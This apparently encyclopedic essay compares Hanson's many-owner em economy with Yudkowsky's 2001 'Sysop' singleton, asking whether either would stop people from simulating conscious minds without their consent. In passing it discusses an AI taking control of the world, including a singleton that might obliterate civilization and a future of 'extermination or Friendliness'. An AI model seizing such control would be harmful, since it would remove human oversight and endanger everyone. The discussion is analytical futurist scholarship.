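# Would a post-singularity singleton forbid simulating people without their consent? Hanson's and Yudkowsky's futures compared

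## What a singleton is, and why it matters who may simulate whom

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence use it to ask whether one power will end up running the world or many will go on competing. The two answers have come to be associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion forum LessWrong, who expects one artificial intelligence to end up in control, and the economist Robin Hanson, who expects many competing owners of wealth and computing power. They debated the question in 2008, and a volume by both men collects the exchange.

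Their disagreement also bears on a moral question. If a computer can run a conscious mind, anyone who owns enough computers can create people and place them in a world of the owner's design without asking whether they want to be there.

In a 2013 LessWrong comment, the user nigerweiss connected the forecast to the moral question. The thread discussed and shared its title with *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism* (Birch 2013), in which the philosopher Jonathan Birch attacked Bostrom's argument that we should take seriously the chance that we are simulated. One user had put the number of simulations that our descendants will run of their own past at zero. nigerweiss replied that unless the future has "a power singlet that forbids dicking with people without their consent", many people will be rich enough to run such a simulation, and some of them will do it for fun. "Power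 singlet" here means a singleton, and nigerweiss restated the condition in brackets as "if Hanson is more right than Yudkowsky". As evidence of the motive, nigerweiss pointed out that people go to Renaissance fairs.

That is weak evidence for a claim about the far future. The argument for the claim is stronger, and it should be stated more carefully.

### The argument in steps

The singularity is the period in which machine intelligence passes human level and changes the world much faster than before. The term does not imply a particular speed or that one project leads. In a multipolar outcome, several powers persist and none can impose its will on all the others. An emulation, or em, is a mind run on a computer by copying the structure of a particular human brain. An ancestor simulation reproduces a civilization's own past, or a variant of it, in enough detail that the simulated people are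 conscious. An unconsented simulation is any simulation containing a conscious mind that has not agreed to be created or kept in it.

These categories overlap only partly. Someone who volunteers for brain copying and wakes up as an em has consented, at least at the start. The inhabitants of an ancestor simulation almost never have. An owner can also create people without their consent in a world that doesn't resemble anyone's past. A participant in the Birch thread said that simulating ancestors would come around twentieth on their own list of things worth simulating, but that most of the other items would contain people too. So even if nobody ever runs an ancestor simulation, people could still be simulated without their consent.

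With the terms in place, the argument runs:

1. No singleton forms.
2. Some of the competing owners are rich enough to simulate conscious people.
3. At least one of those owners wants to do it without asking them.
4. Nobody stops that owner.
5. Therefore somebody runs unconsented simulations.

The claim about wealth rests on physics and economics. According to the comment, the hardware would take hundreds of kilograms of matter, computing at the fundamental limits, plus a supply of energy. If that is anywhere near right, many people in a very rich civilization could afford it.

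The claim about motive is stronger the more owners there are. Suppose each rich owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever running such a simulation, and the owners decide independently. With *n* owners, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for a thousand owners and over 99.99% for ten thousand. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why preventing every such simulation looks so difficult in a multipolar world, where one willing owner is enough. The reasoning could fail if the owners share a law, an upbringing or a strong distaste for the practice, because their choices would no longer be independent and adding more owners would add much less to the risk.

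People disagree about whether anyone would want to create such a simulation. One participant in the thread had met plenty of people who thought somebody would, but nobody who wanted to do it personally. The essay *Simulation Inferences* takes the opposite view, that historians at least would probably "dearly love to re-run the past". Harris makes the most developed sceptical case in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, arguing that any posthuman civilization (one with technology far beyond ours) is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its evolutionary history.

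Harris could be right about that and the comment's moral complaint would still stand. "Not a significant number" could mean a few simulations, and each of those would contain people who never agreed to be there. The number matters much more for the separate question of whether we are simulated, which depends on how many simulated people there are compared with unsimulated ones.

Here nigerweiss assumes, without saying so, that nobody would stop the owner. He or she goes from "no single power forbids it" to "some of them will do it", as though only a single power could forbid anything. Yet many prohibitions work tolerably well today in a world of nearly two hundred states. Another participant in the thread replied that a general consensus would probably ban a simulated universe containing the Killing Fields of Cambodia, provided that people still governed themselves by then. Such a consensus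 might not hold against the one owner in ten thousand, but the absence of a singleton isn't enough to show that it would fail.

### Why the converse does not follow

The steps above are an argument that if no singleton forms, somebody will simulate people without their consent. It does not follow that a singleton would put an end to such simulations, though many readers will infer this. That inference is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

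By analogy, a town with no council will probably contain some unsafe houses, because somebody will build cheaply and nobody will object. But having a council doesn't guarantee that every house is safe. The council has to care about safety, pass a building code and send inspectors, and it might build unsafe houses itself.

A singleton might have no objection to simulating people without their consent. It might run such simulations itself, for research or amusement, and no outside power could make it stop. Or it might ban them but fail to detect one running on a private machine. Anyone who claims that a singleton would prevent these simulations therefore needs separate evidence that whoever controls it objects to them and that it can detect and stop them.

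The comment is more precise than its gloss, "If Hanson is more right than Yudkowsky." Its condition is that no singleton forbids such treatment, which is also true if a singleton exists and permits it. The gloss covers only the case with no singleton. A reader who remembers only the gloss will think Yudkowsky's forecast implies a ban, but an AI could take control and still allow such treatment.

LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry last updated in 2020, notes that a singleton need not support a civilization and may even obliterate it on coming to power. The wider condition would then be met, since no power would forbid simulating people. But no rich hobbyists would survive to do it, so the prediction that many wealthy people will exist would fail. The narrower claim, about a multipolar world, is therefore the one worth defending.

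### What counts as a singleton

According to Bostrom, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton can be organized internally in almost any way. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. A human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced to superintelligence could also become a singleton if it achieved world domination. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach.

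Two of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and together they count as an agency in his broad sense. The other is a moral code that enforces itself. Its followers favour one another, and once enough of them do so and can check who complies, it becomes in outsiders' interest to join, until everyone has. If the code is then prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole society, Bostrom calls the result a singleton. This is a very broad use of the word, and it is debatable whether a shared code could control simulations as a single power could.

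A singleton can leave the agents within it a great deal of freedom. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, where a variety of agents pursue their own goals, and says its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what it does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He also warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or meddlesome like large human bureaucracies.

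A singleton might therefore decline to impose the ban or fail to enforce it. If it permits wide private freedom, that might include letting people use their own computers as they like. Enforcement could fail because the second of Bostrom's powers covers only *major* features of the domain. A government can levy taxes and draw borders without knowing what each machine on its territory is computing, so an agency could fully meet the definition and still miss a simulation on a private computer.

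According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples are arms races, extreme inequality, evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes, and a race to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared. One of Hanson's models predicts this waste where no singleton exists.

Unconsented simulation doesn't fit well on this list. An arms race harms the parties to it, so they have a reason to want an authority that can end it. The victims of an unconsented simulation are inside the computer, so they can't take part in the negotiations and probably don't know that any are taking place. A singleton could coordinate very well and serve every party that helped set it up, yet do nothing for simulated people. The same is true of a democratic singleton, unless simulated people can vote or the voters happen to care about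 them.

Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and his main worry about creating one is that it might turn out bad. When a single state goes wrong, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and more successful neighbours offer a model for reform. If a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilization does, and none of these remedies is available. Simulated people could hardly emigrate in any case, but under a bad singleton they would also lose the chance, which they might have in a multipolar world, that an outside power would find out about them and take their side.

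### How likely a singleton is

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but considers it "more likely true than not".

His first reason is that human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and now to multinational organizations and regional alliances, a trend that leads to one agency at the top if it continues. He also argues that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and artificial intelligence might help a central power. A single agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. Otherwise, support for a singleton might build slowly, or suddenly after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the two world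 wars. Once in place, a singleton with good enough security technology might last forever.

The historical argument looks weak. The trend is real up to the nation state, but neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations came close to having Bostrom's two powers, so the last step has no precedent. Bostrom himself notes that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralized control harder. The argument from a technological lead is more serious and does not depend on the trend. It depends on whether somebody will get that far ahead, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

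The hypothesis is only that a singleton will form "eventually," so it would be true even if one formed after a thousand years of competition among many powers. Hanson could then be right about everything that happens in the meantime, and there would be ample time to run a great many simulations before anyone could forbid them. It matters to the people inside those simulations when a singleton forms, but the hypothesis doesn't include a date.

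### Whether there is anybody in the simulation

All of this assumes that a simulated person can be conscious. This assumption is called substrate-independence. It holds that the pattern of a system's processing makes it conscious, whatever it runs on, so a computer running a suitable computation would have experiences as a brain does. This does not imply that every program depicting a person is conscious, because the computation must have the right structure. People who accept substrate-independence disagree about which structure that is.

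The usual argument that a simulated person would be conscious is a thought experiment in which someone replaces the neurons of a living brain, one at a time, with devices that respond to their neighbours exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they report about being conscious, and it is hard to believe that experience vanishes at some particular neuron. The usual objection is that simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Consciousness, like wetness, may depend on what a thing physically is and does, in which case even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious. Nobody has a test that decides between these views, because the person whose neurons were replaced would claim to be conscious either way.

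nigerweiss leaned towards the computational side, and wrote in another thread that it would be hard to design a human-style system without some similar internal behaviour that it could talk about. That may explain why such a system would *report* experiences. The opponents of substrate-independence doubt that it explains the experiences.

If substrate-independence is false, the moral question disappears, because a simulation would contain no one who could give or withhold consent. A ruler would have no more reason to ban a simulated plague than a film about one. We also could not be living in a simulation, since we are conscious. A ruler who was unsure whether substrate-independence is true might still ban such simulations as a precaution. The forecasts about power depend less on substrate-independence. An em that did a lawyer's work and felt nothing would still compete with human lawyers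 for clients and make its owner rich.

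## Hanson's future of many competing owners, from 1994 to The Age of Em

Hanson published an early version of his forecast, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in the futurist magazine *Extropy*. It supposes that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone can write software as intelligent as a person. Hanson compared this to moving a program onto a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she understands its language. Engineers would likewise need a good model of each small part of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) and a map of how one person's parts connect, but no theory of how people think.

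Once one em exists, copying it is cheap. The copy needs no childhood or training and can start work as soon as a factory has built its hardware.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer, already an em, who doesn't care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her spouse and her job, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on the wage it could earn as a lawyer. While wages are high, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the lender and still be glad to exist. So the lawyer keeps agreeing until the wage for contract law falls to the least she would accept.

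Hanson expects wages to fall while total wealth rises, and an example with invented figures shows how both can happen. If 1,000 human contract lawyers each earn 100,000 dollars a year, and a copy needs 20,000 dollars a year for hardware and will work for 5,000 more, then making copies is profitable until the wage falls to 25,000 dollars. If clients buy ten times as much legal work at that price, lawyers as a group, copies included, earn 250 million dollars instead of 100 million, though each earns a quarter of the old wage.

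The mechanism works with only a few willing lawyers, as long as there are enough of them that they can't collude to fix the price. Others can refuse to live so cheaply, but they will lose their clients. Hanson expects a large fraction of all contract lawyers to end up as copies of one person.

Hanson doesn't deny that most people today would turn down a life at subsistence. But he argues that lenders would look for the few capable people who value life even when it is hard, because their copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. A copy has exactly the same values as its original, so copies of a handful of unusual people could soon make up most of the workforce. Hanson expects competition over many rounds of copying to eliminate spending on "frills" that add nothing to long-run productivity.

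Two decades later, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded the scenario into a whole society. Hanson estimates that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people to compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, nearly all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population able to outgrow its output ends up near subsistence. Ems would be poor only in that sense, since they need not suffer hunger or sickness and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, though they might work twelve hours a day. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sharp critic of the book, wrote for Econlib that Malthus's model has failed for biological humans for centuries, but granted that it would apply to minds that can be copied like software.

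### How fast the economy could grow

Hanson's estimate of the growth rate comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) he took estimates of world output over the last two million years, 54 data points in all, and fitted them with a few periods of steady exponential growth that he calls modes. He joined each mode to the next with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), in which x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. A large value of *a* makes the changeover sudden and a value near zero makes it gradual. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply (*a* = 2.4), while industry has been taking over from farming very slowly (*a* = 0.094). He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. The May 2000 revision gives these doubling times:

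| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

If another mode arrives and the speed-up resembles one of these three, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought the change would probably come within a century. He was more cautious in the abstract of a later version, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

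"Weakly" is accurate because three speed-ups are a tiny sample, and one of them concerns the size of animals' brains rather than economic output. The result also depends on the choice of formula. When Hanson simply added four exponential curves together, the same method gave a next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who had also modelled this history thought the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might be no more help than talking it over.

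We can now check one part of Hanson's fit. He dated the point when the old and new modes contribute equally to 2020, and his formula makes the economy's growth rate at that point the average of the two modes' rates. That implies a doubling time of about twelve and a half years. In the decade before 2020, the world economy grew by about 3% a year, which means doubling in more than twenty years. The industrial mode has been slower than he estimated, and his figure for the next mode depends on it. His precise figures therefore deserve little trust, but correcting this error would still leave a forecast of growth far faster than today's. A 150-fold speed-up from the 15 years that he gave as the actual doubling time in 2000 would mean doubling in about five weeks.

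The history alone doesn't show what the next growth mode would be. Hanson's candidate is ems, because factories could produce these workers as fast as they produce machines. Today an economy can build more factories in a few years but must wait two decades for people to staff them.

### Who would be rich

nigerweiss's argument needs many people rich enough to run a simulation, and most of the inhabitants of Hanson's future are nothing of the kind. Hanson does expect a larger share of the world's income to go to wages, because there would be so many workers. But an em on Malthusian wages spends most of them on hardware, energy and cooling, so the money passes to whoever owns the machines. In the 1994 version, much of the rest goes to the lenders who paid for the copying.

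In Hanson's future, biological humans could no longer earn wages, but those with shares, land or loans to ems would become much richer. He expects humans' share of all wealth to fall while their total wealth rises fast.

In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts an economy that doubles every month or faster. He expects this era to last about two years. If the economy doubles monthly, someone who starts the era with $10,000 in assets, earns a return equal to the economy's growth, and reinvests all of it would see those assets double 24 times in two years. They would grow about 17 million-fold (2²⁴ is 16,777,216), to roughly $168 billion.

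The result depends heavily on spending. An owner who withdraws 4,000 dollars at the end of every month still finishes with about 101 billion dollars, but one who needs 11,000 a month runs out of money in the fourth month. Someone who starts with no assets and can no longer earn a wage does not benefit from the doubling.

The 168 billion dollars also wouldn't buy 17 million times as much of everything. Everyone else's 10,000 dollars would have grown at the same rate, so land in a fine old city would be as hard to afford as before. But the money would buy many more computers, which someone would need to simulate people, because the growing economy would consist largely of factories making them.

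How many people end up rich depends on who owns assets when the change comes. Hanson has advised people since 1994 to diversify out of wages, and he suggested that the law let them trade part of their future earnings for shares in mutual funds. He admits that many may not bother and may later demand that politicians fix the mistake. In that case, he would tax ems and their copies and pay the proceeds to those who lost out, rather than ban copying. He notes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

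In another post, for Econlib (2016), Caplan complained that Hanson describes all this in lurid language. Hanson says that ordinary humans will be "sidelined" and earn nothing, but in Caplan's plain English, biological humans will enjoy immense prosperity. Caplan's description is fair for humans who own something. If ownership were spread as widely as it is in rich countries today, millions of very wealthy people would live beside a far larger population of poor workers, which is all that nigerweiss's premise requires.

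Competition does weaken the premise about motive. nigerweiss expects some of the rich to simulate people for fun, but Hanson expects selection to remove frills of that kind. An em lineage that spent its income on re-running the Middle Ages could afford fewer copies than its rivals and would dwindle. Selection would affect biological humans much less, because they can't copy themselves and would live through the whole era with the values they have now. They would also own a great deal of capital, so if anyone in this future runs simulations as a hobby, it will probably be them.

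### The race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied the same reasoning to space colonization. He imagined small craft, called seeds, that land at stars, grow colonies and launch more seeds. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how far and fast its seeds fly, and how well it protects them against dust and cosmic rays.

In Hanson's model, a colony that launches *N* seeds, of which one in *A* survives the trip, has an average of *N/A* daughter colonies. If *N/A* is above one, some of the colony's descendants can trade the extra growth for speed, for instance by launching sooner, and so pull ahead. The leading colonists therefore travel at the highest average speed that still lets *N/A* equal one, which means that an average of one seed per colony succeeds. Colonists who stop to build something lasting fall behind the leaders.

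Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Even colonists who fell behind would hurry after the colonization front and leave most nearby resources unused, if they kept their ancestors' preferences.

Two of Hanson's assumptions rule out a singleton. He assumes that colonies are free to follow different strategies, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty stars, so each star goes to the first to arrive. He makes the second assumption because policing craft moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light looks very hard. If one authority had allotted the stars in advance and could enforce the allotment, colonists would gain nothing by rushing. Hanson has always acknowledged that unified control would be an exception. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) wrote that evolution rules in the long run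 "short of a unified control over the universe", and in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) said that how our descendants behave in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

The selection effect also requires many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives evolution plenty of time. Settlers who crossed vast distances in one jump would pass through few generations, so their founders' values might survive.

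The race matters to a ban on simulations mostly because an authority that formed on Earth after the first seeds had left could not catch them if they were already travelling at the top speed. The colonists at the front would have little to spare for simulating anybody, but Hanson's model does not rule out simulations by slower settlers who came later with different tastes.

### What ems own, and what others could do to them

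In *The Age of Em*, Hanson mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. His world of many competing owners is therefore partly an assumption, and he doesn't claim to have ruled out other outcomes. He considers stronger global governance as one variation. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans, because a ruler could think faster than the subjects and fill the most trusted posts with copies of himself or herself. He accepts that worldwide coordination to restrict copying could prevent wages from collapsing, but it would require strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

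Ems in the book own property, make contracts and live under law. Some legal work gets easier. A court could consult an archived copy of a defendant to find out what he knew and meant at the time, and the police could send a short-lived copy of an officer through someone's private files, with permission to report only the crimes it found. Hanson leaves open who may create a copy of whom, saying that many legal regimes are possible. He adds that ems who can veto copies of themselves feel a stronger ownership of their existence, which allows for ems who have no veto.

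Most of the work is done by what Hanson calls spurs, copies made for a short task that end or retire when it is done. Hanson thinks ems would regard ending a spur as something like a stretch of time they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* picks out his statement that "when life is cheap, death can be cheap as well" and responds, "Really?"

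Ems also agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time. Each simulation serves several purposes, and one effect is to keep ems honest, because an em in an unusual situation will suspect a test. They give this consent in advance and in general terms. An em who has since changed her mind can't refuse a particular simulation while she believes it is real.

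The great fear for ems is theft. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an em could make millions of duplicates and keep them hidden, "tortured into working as slaves". Torturing an em need not leave physical evidence, so some ems might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. In The Age of Em, mind-theft still threatens ems with torture and slavery, and it arouses great moral outrage.

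He also wrote in the same article that investors who wanted more willing workers might try drugs or torture on an em, then restart it from the same saved state and try again. He didn't advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. But if such experiments worked, he wrote, "someone somewhere would likely use them". Nineteen years later, nigerweiss used the same reasoning, with fun as the motive instead of profit.

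Caplan thinks slavery would be common among ems. Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, where he treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, all of which a slave's owner usually holds. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. A free em already works for little more than the cost of its hardware, and a slave's owner would have to pay that cost too, so the owner would gain little by not paying wages.

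This is a good argument about slaves kept for their wages, but it doesn't apply to people who want captives for other reasons, such as a sadist or a historian who wants to re-run a plague. Hanson mentions one obstacle to them, which is cost. He says that filling a virtual world with intelligent characters would usually be prohibitively expensive, because each character needs about as much hardware as the em it entertains. An em on subsistence wages couldn't afford that, but someone with 168 billion dollars could.

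### Whether emulation will come in time

Hanson's future depends on brain emulation, a technology that barely exists. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. They call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on someone's diary doesn't count, because it will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

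Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of the brains of the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the worm to roughly 100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Other groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of processors, though with highly simplified neurons. The field still lacks data on how neurons behave. No one has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once, and nobody knows how to work out a neuron's function from its wiring alone.

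Emulating a mouse brain is still a long way off. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200 to $300 million and human checking another $7 to $21 billion, although better software should greatly reduce the cost of checking. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

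Cost is a further problem for Hanson's wage argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, estimates with the help of an AI model that a single human emulation running at normal speed needs 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. If a chip cost one dollar an hour to run, an em on 20,000 chips would cost 20,000 dollars an hour. That would have to fall more than 200-fold before the em could undercut a human lawyer who charges 100 dollars an hour. The memo adds that most emulations so far leave out the changes in connections by which a brain learns, and that a human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, which is too short even for a spur with an hour's work to do.

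The main objection to the scenario is that human-level artificial intelligence will arrive before ems do. The memo predicts AI at that level within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and considers it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. Even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would take at least about another year, because workers would still have to fix, slice, stain and image the tissue. Ems would then enter an economy that already had cheap artificial workers, so their labour would never be scarce and valuable.

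In 1994 Hanson made the difficulty of AI an explicit condition of his scenario, and said in a footnote that this difficulty was his impression from nine years of AI research. In *The Age of Em* he argued that the rate of progress suggested AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. According to the blog post *The coming AI phase change* (2016), he had also informally asked various AI researchers and concluded that human-level AI was still a couple of centuries away. He expected the em economy to double many times before then, and he thought even human-level AI was unlikely to let one project take over the world.

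Hanson's reply depends on the rate of progress he measured before 2016. If that rate has since changed, his conclusion about ems no longer follows. Much of the economics would still apply. The argument about wages requires workers that can be copied cheaply, and capable AI systems fit that description at least as well as ems do. Hanson noted in 1994 that his advice to hold assets was the same in either case. An AI-first economy could therefore still produce very rich owners of capital. But its workers would not be copies of particular human beings, so a rich owner could have an enormous workforce without simulating anyone.

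## Yudkowsky's 2001 singleton and its rule against simulating people without consent

In Hanson's future, anyone who owns enough computers can run a conscious captive unless somebody finds out and steps in. In March 2001, Yudkowsky described a future in which the owner's computers would not run the program. He was writing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for the futurist movement whose magazine had printed Hanson's upload forecast. The thread has the same title as Hanson's paper *How To Live In A Simulation*, which is about how people should behave if they might be simulated. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, working on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however powerful it becomes.

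In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, a reply to Bostrom on 14 March, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected the idea that amoral posthumans simulate whole civilizations, adding that he could do little about it if it were true. He argued that civilization seemed to be heading for "either extermination or Friendliness", and that neither future allows such simulations, because an AI that exterminated humanity would leave no rich descendants to run them and a Friendly AI in charge would forbid them. The argument leaves out the future Hanson expects, in which people survive and nobody is in charge. It also assumes that an AI that had killed everyone would not simulate people for its own reasons.

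### Citizens from the first moment of consciousness

Yudkowsky called the ruling superintelligence the Sysop, short for system operator. It would act as the operating system of a region of space and enforce the rights of everybody in it. He expected its "Citizenship Rules" to forbid simulating a person without their consent, including when someone enters a virtual reality to live that person's life from the inside.

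Yudkowsky gave the reason for the rule on 19 March, in a reply to list member Lee Corbin. Corbin saw nothing wrong with creating conscious beings in a simulation, running them at any speed and shutting them down, as long as their creator was never cruel. Yudkowsky replied that every conscious being is a citizen, who serves other people's purposes only by agreement. Once something in a simulation becomes conscious, its creator can't make it stay there, or even make it speak to them again. Having made it gives the creator no right to command it. Yudkowsky had taken the same view of people who build an AI in January, when he told another member that even a Friendly AI would feel no obligation to humans merely because they wrote its source code.

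The rule also covers copies of oneself. Robert Bradbury (2001), in the same thread, asked about someone who runs a copy of himself, lets it develop, and then takes the improvements back. Yudkowsky answered that the copy would have exactly the same rights as the original. Anyone who wants to merge with a copy must decide to do so beforehand and still agree after waking up as the copy. The original also could not read the copy's mind without permission. This is much stricter than the general advance consent that Hanson later described among ems. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a spur that changed its mind about ending could refuse.

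### Consent to a simulation one doesn't know about

Some people might want to simulate a life so that they can live it themselves. Yudkowsky wrote on 15 March that a fan of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, for example, could live in Buffy's world among realistic characters, adopt her personality, take on her memories and push his own to the back of his mind. The fan could also dampen the thoughts that remind him none of it is real. But he would have to remember enough of the outside world to keep consenting. A Buffy with only her own memories would not agree to stay in her horrible world, and if she left, she might not choose to take back the fan's memories.

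A completely unknowing simulation would therefore be legal only if the simulated personality would consent to it and be willing to take back the true memories afterwards. Few historical figures would qualify. Yudkowsky thought he might, because he would accept pain for a good enough reason, and he concluded that he was more likely than most people to be a simulation. He told the list that, in that case, everyone else on it was a zombie, the philosophical term for something that behaves like a person but has no experiences.

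In his first post, he had written that the rules might tolerate a lack of consent during the simulation if the person would almost certainly approve afterward. He didn't expect Friendliness to work that way, but admitted he could be wrong. This exception would be wide, because whoever restores the person's memories may also be able to influence whether they approve.

Even the two stricter conditions would let a creator fill a world with people picked because they would consent to it, much as Hanson's lenders look for the few workers who will put up with a hard life. One of Yudkowsky's jokes illustrates this. Bradbury had claimed that the creator of a simulated universe has every right to shut it down once it stops being useful. On 16 March Yudkowsky replied that Bradbury must then be the simulation, since a man with those opinions would agree to exist for a while and vanish at the end. He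 added that Bradbury was the usual template for "24-hour boyfriends". Yudkowsky did suggest that installing "mental coercions" in a copy might be illegal, but copying someone who is agreeable by nature requires no coercion.

### What a creator would owe

Yudkowsky guessed that the Sysop would also require every new citizen to have a Minimum Living Space, perhaps enough matter to run at full speed as a superintelligence, without running out of storage, until the universe ended or new territory opened up. People could create a new citizen only if they had a spare unit of this space to give. Giving only one unit to a newcomer designed with an urge to reproduce would probably count as child abuse, so the creator would have to hand over more, perhaps a thousand units or a thousandth of everything the creator owned.

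Samantha Atkins (2001), also in the thread, asked whether people who create minds on their own hardware must supply them with resources forever, and whether that wouldn't coerce the creator. The endowment partly addresses this concern, because a creator would have to provide resources only once, at the start, and could avoid doing so by creating nobody.

It would also prevent Hanson's economy, because nobody could create workers who start with nothing. In a footnote to a longer work published that June, Yudkowsky worried that humanity might otherwise clone itself "into abject poverty three subjective seconds after the Singularity".

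Having to endow each simulated person would hardly deter the rich, however. Yudkowsky estimated that the solar system holds billions, and perhaps quadrillions, of these units for every living person. An owner with a quadrillion could endow ten billion people a hundred thousand times over. The people in a simulation must therefore rely on their right to leave it, and that right depends on enforcement.

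### Bradbury's brown dwarf

On 15 March, Bradbury asked how anybody could know or control what other people do with their computronium (matter arranged for computing). An inspector looking for illegal technology would have to take everything apart down to the atoms, so he argued that any rules would have to be voluntary. Everyone would freely adopt the same rules only if they all shared the same information and experiences, and Bradbury wasn't sure he would give up being himself for that. He said he would go to a nearby brown dwarf (a body too small to shine like a star) and turn it into a land of carnage, suffering and death. He saw no harm in this because it would all be virtual. The inhabitants might disagree, but he thought their opinions wouldn't count because they wouldn't be real either.

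Yudkowsky replied the same day that you would own your computing matter but control it only through the Sysop's API. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program can make of another. A program on an ordinary computer can't write to the disk directly and has to ask the operating system, which may refuse. Likewise, an owner who tried to violate someone's citizenship rights would get an error message.

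This answers the problem of inspection well, because no inspector has to search private machines if their owners never had direct control of them. But it works only where the Sysop is already in place. Yudkowsky accepted this in a reply to another member, Dave Sill, on 19 March. He wrote that the rules become facts within a region if a superintelligence capable of implementing them does so there. He wanted the region to be as large as possible and include at least this solar system. If Bradbury reached his brown dwarf first, the Sysop's rules wouldn't apply there.

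Sill also asked how Yudkowsky would detect consciousness. Yudkowsky answered, "I don't know," and added that if no obvious objective definition turned up, he would settle for whatever the Friendly AI came up with. The scheme depends on detecting consciousness, because the Sysop can refuse a request to create an unwilling person only if it can tell that the request would create a person.

Bradbury predicted that people would respond to the rule by building things that walk and talk like conscious beings but fall outside the legal definition. Yudkowsky thought they should do exactly that, and recommended using such zombies for historical simulations. His answer assumes that the Sysop's definition is correct. If it were too narrow, this workaround would fill simulations with real people who had no rights, and the Sysop would allow it.

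Bradbury also complained that Yudkowsky treated consciousness as all or nothing, whereas existing law lets guardians make decisions for some conscious beings. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could create a mind so weak that they could boss it around, which, taken literally, would make it hard for parents to raise children.

He offered all of this as his best guesses about what a Friendly AI would do. He told Bradbury that programming such an AI doesn't mean you get to make the rules.

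### The case for having a Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design document, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why he expected a Sysop. He started with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as uploads in independent communities called polises, each a few metres across and holding trillions of minds or more. Egan's polises are peaceful, but Yudkowsky doubted that real ones would be.

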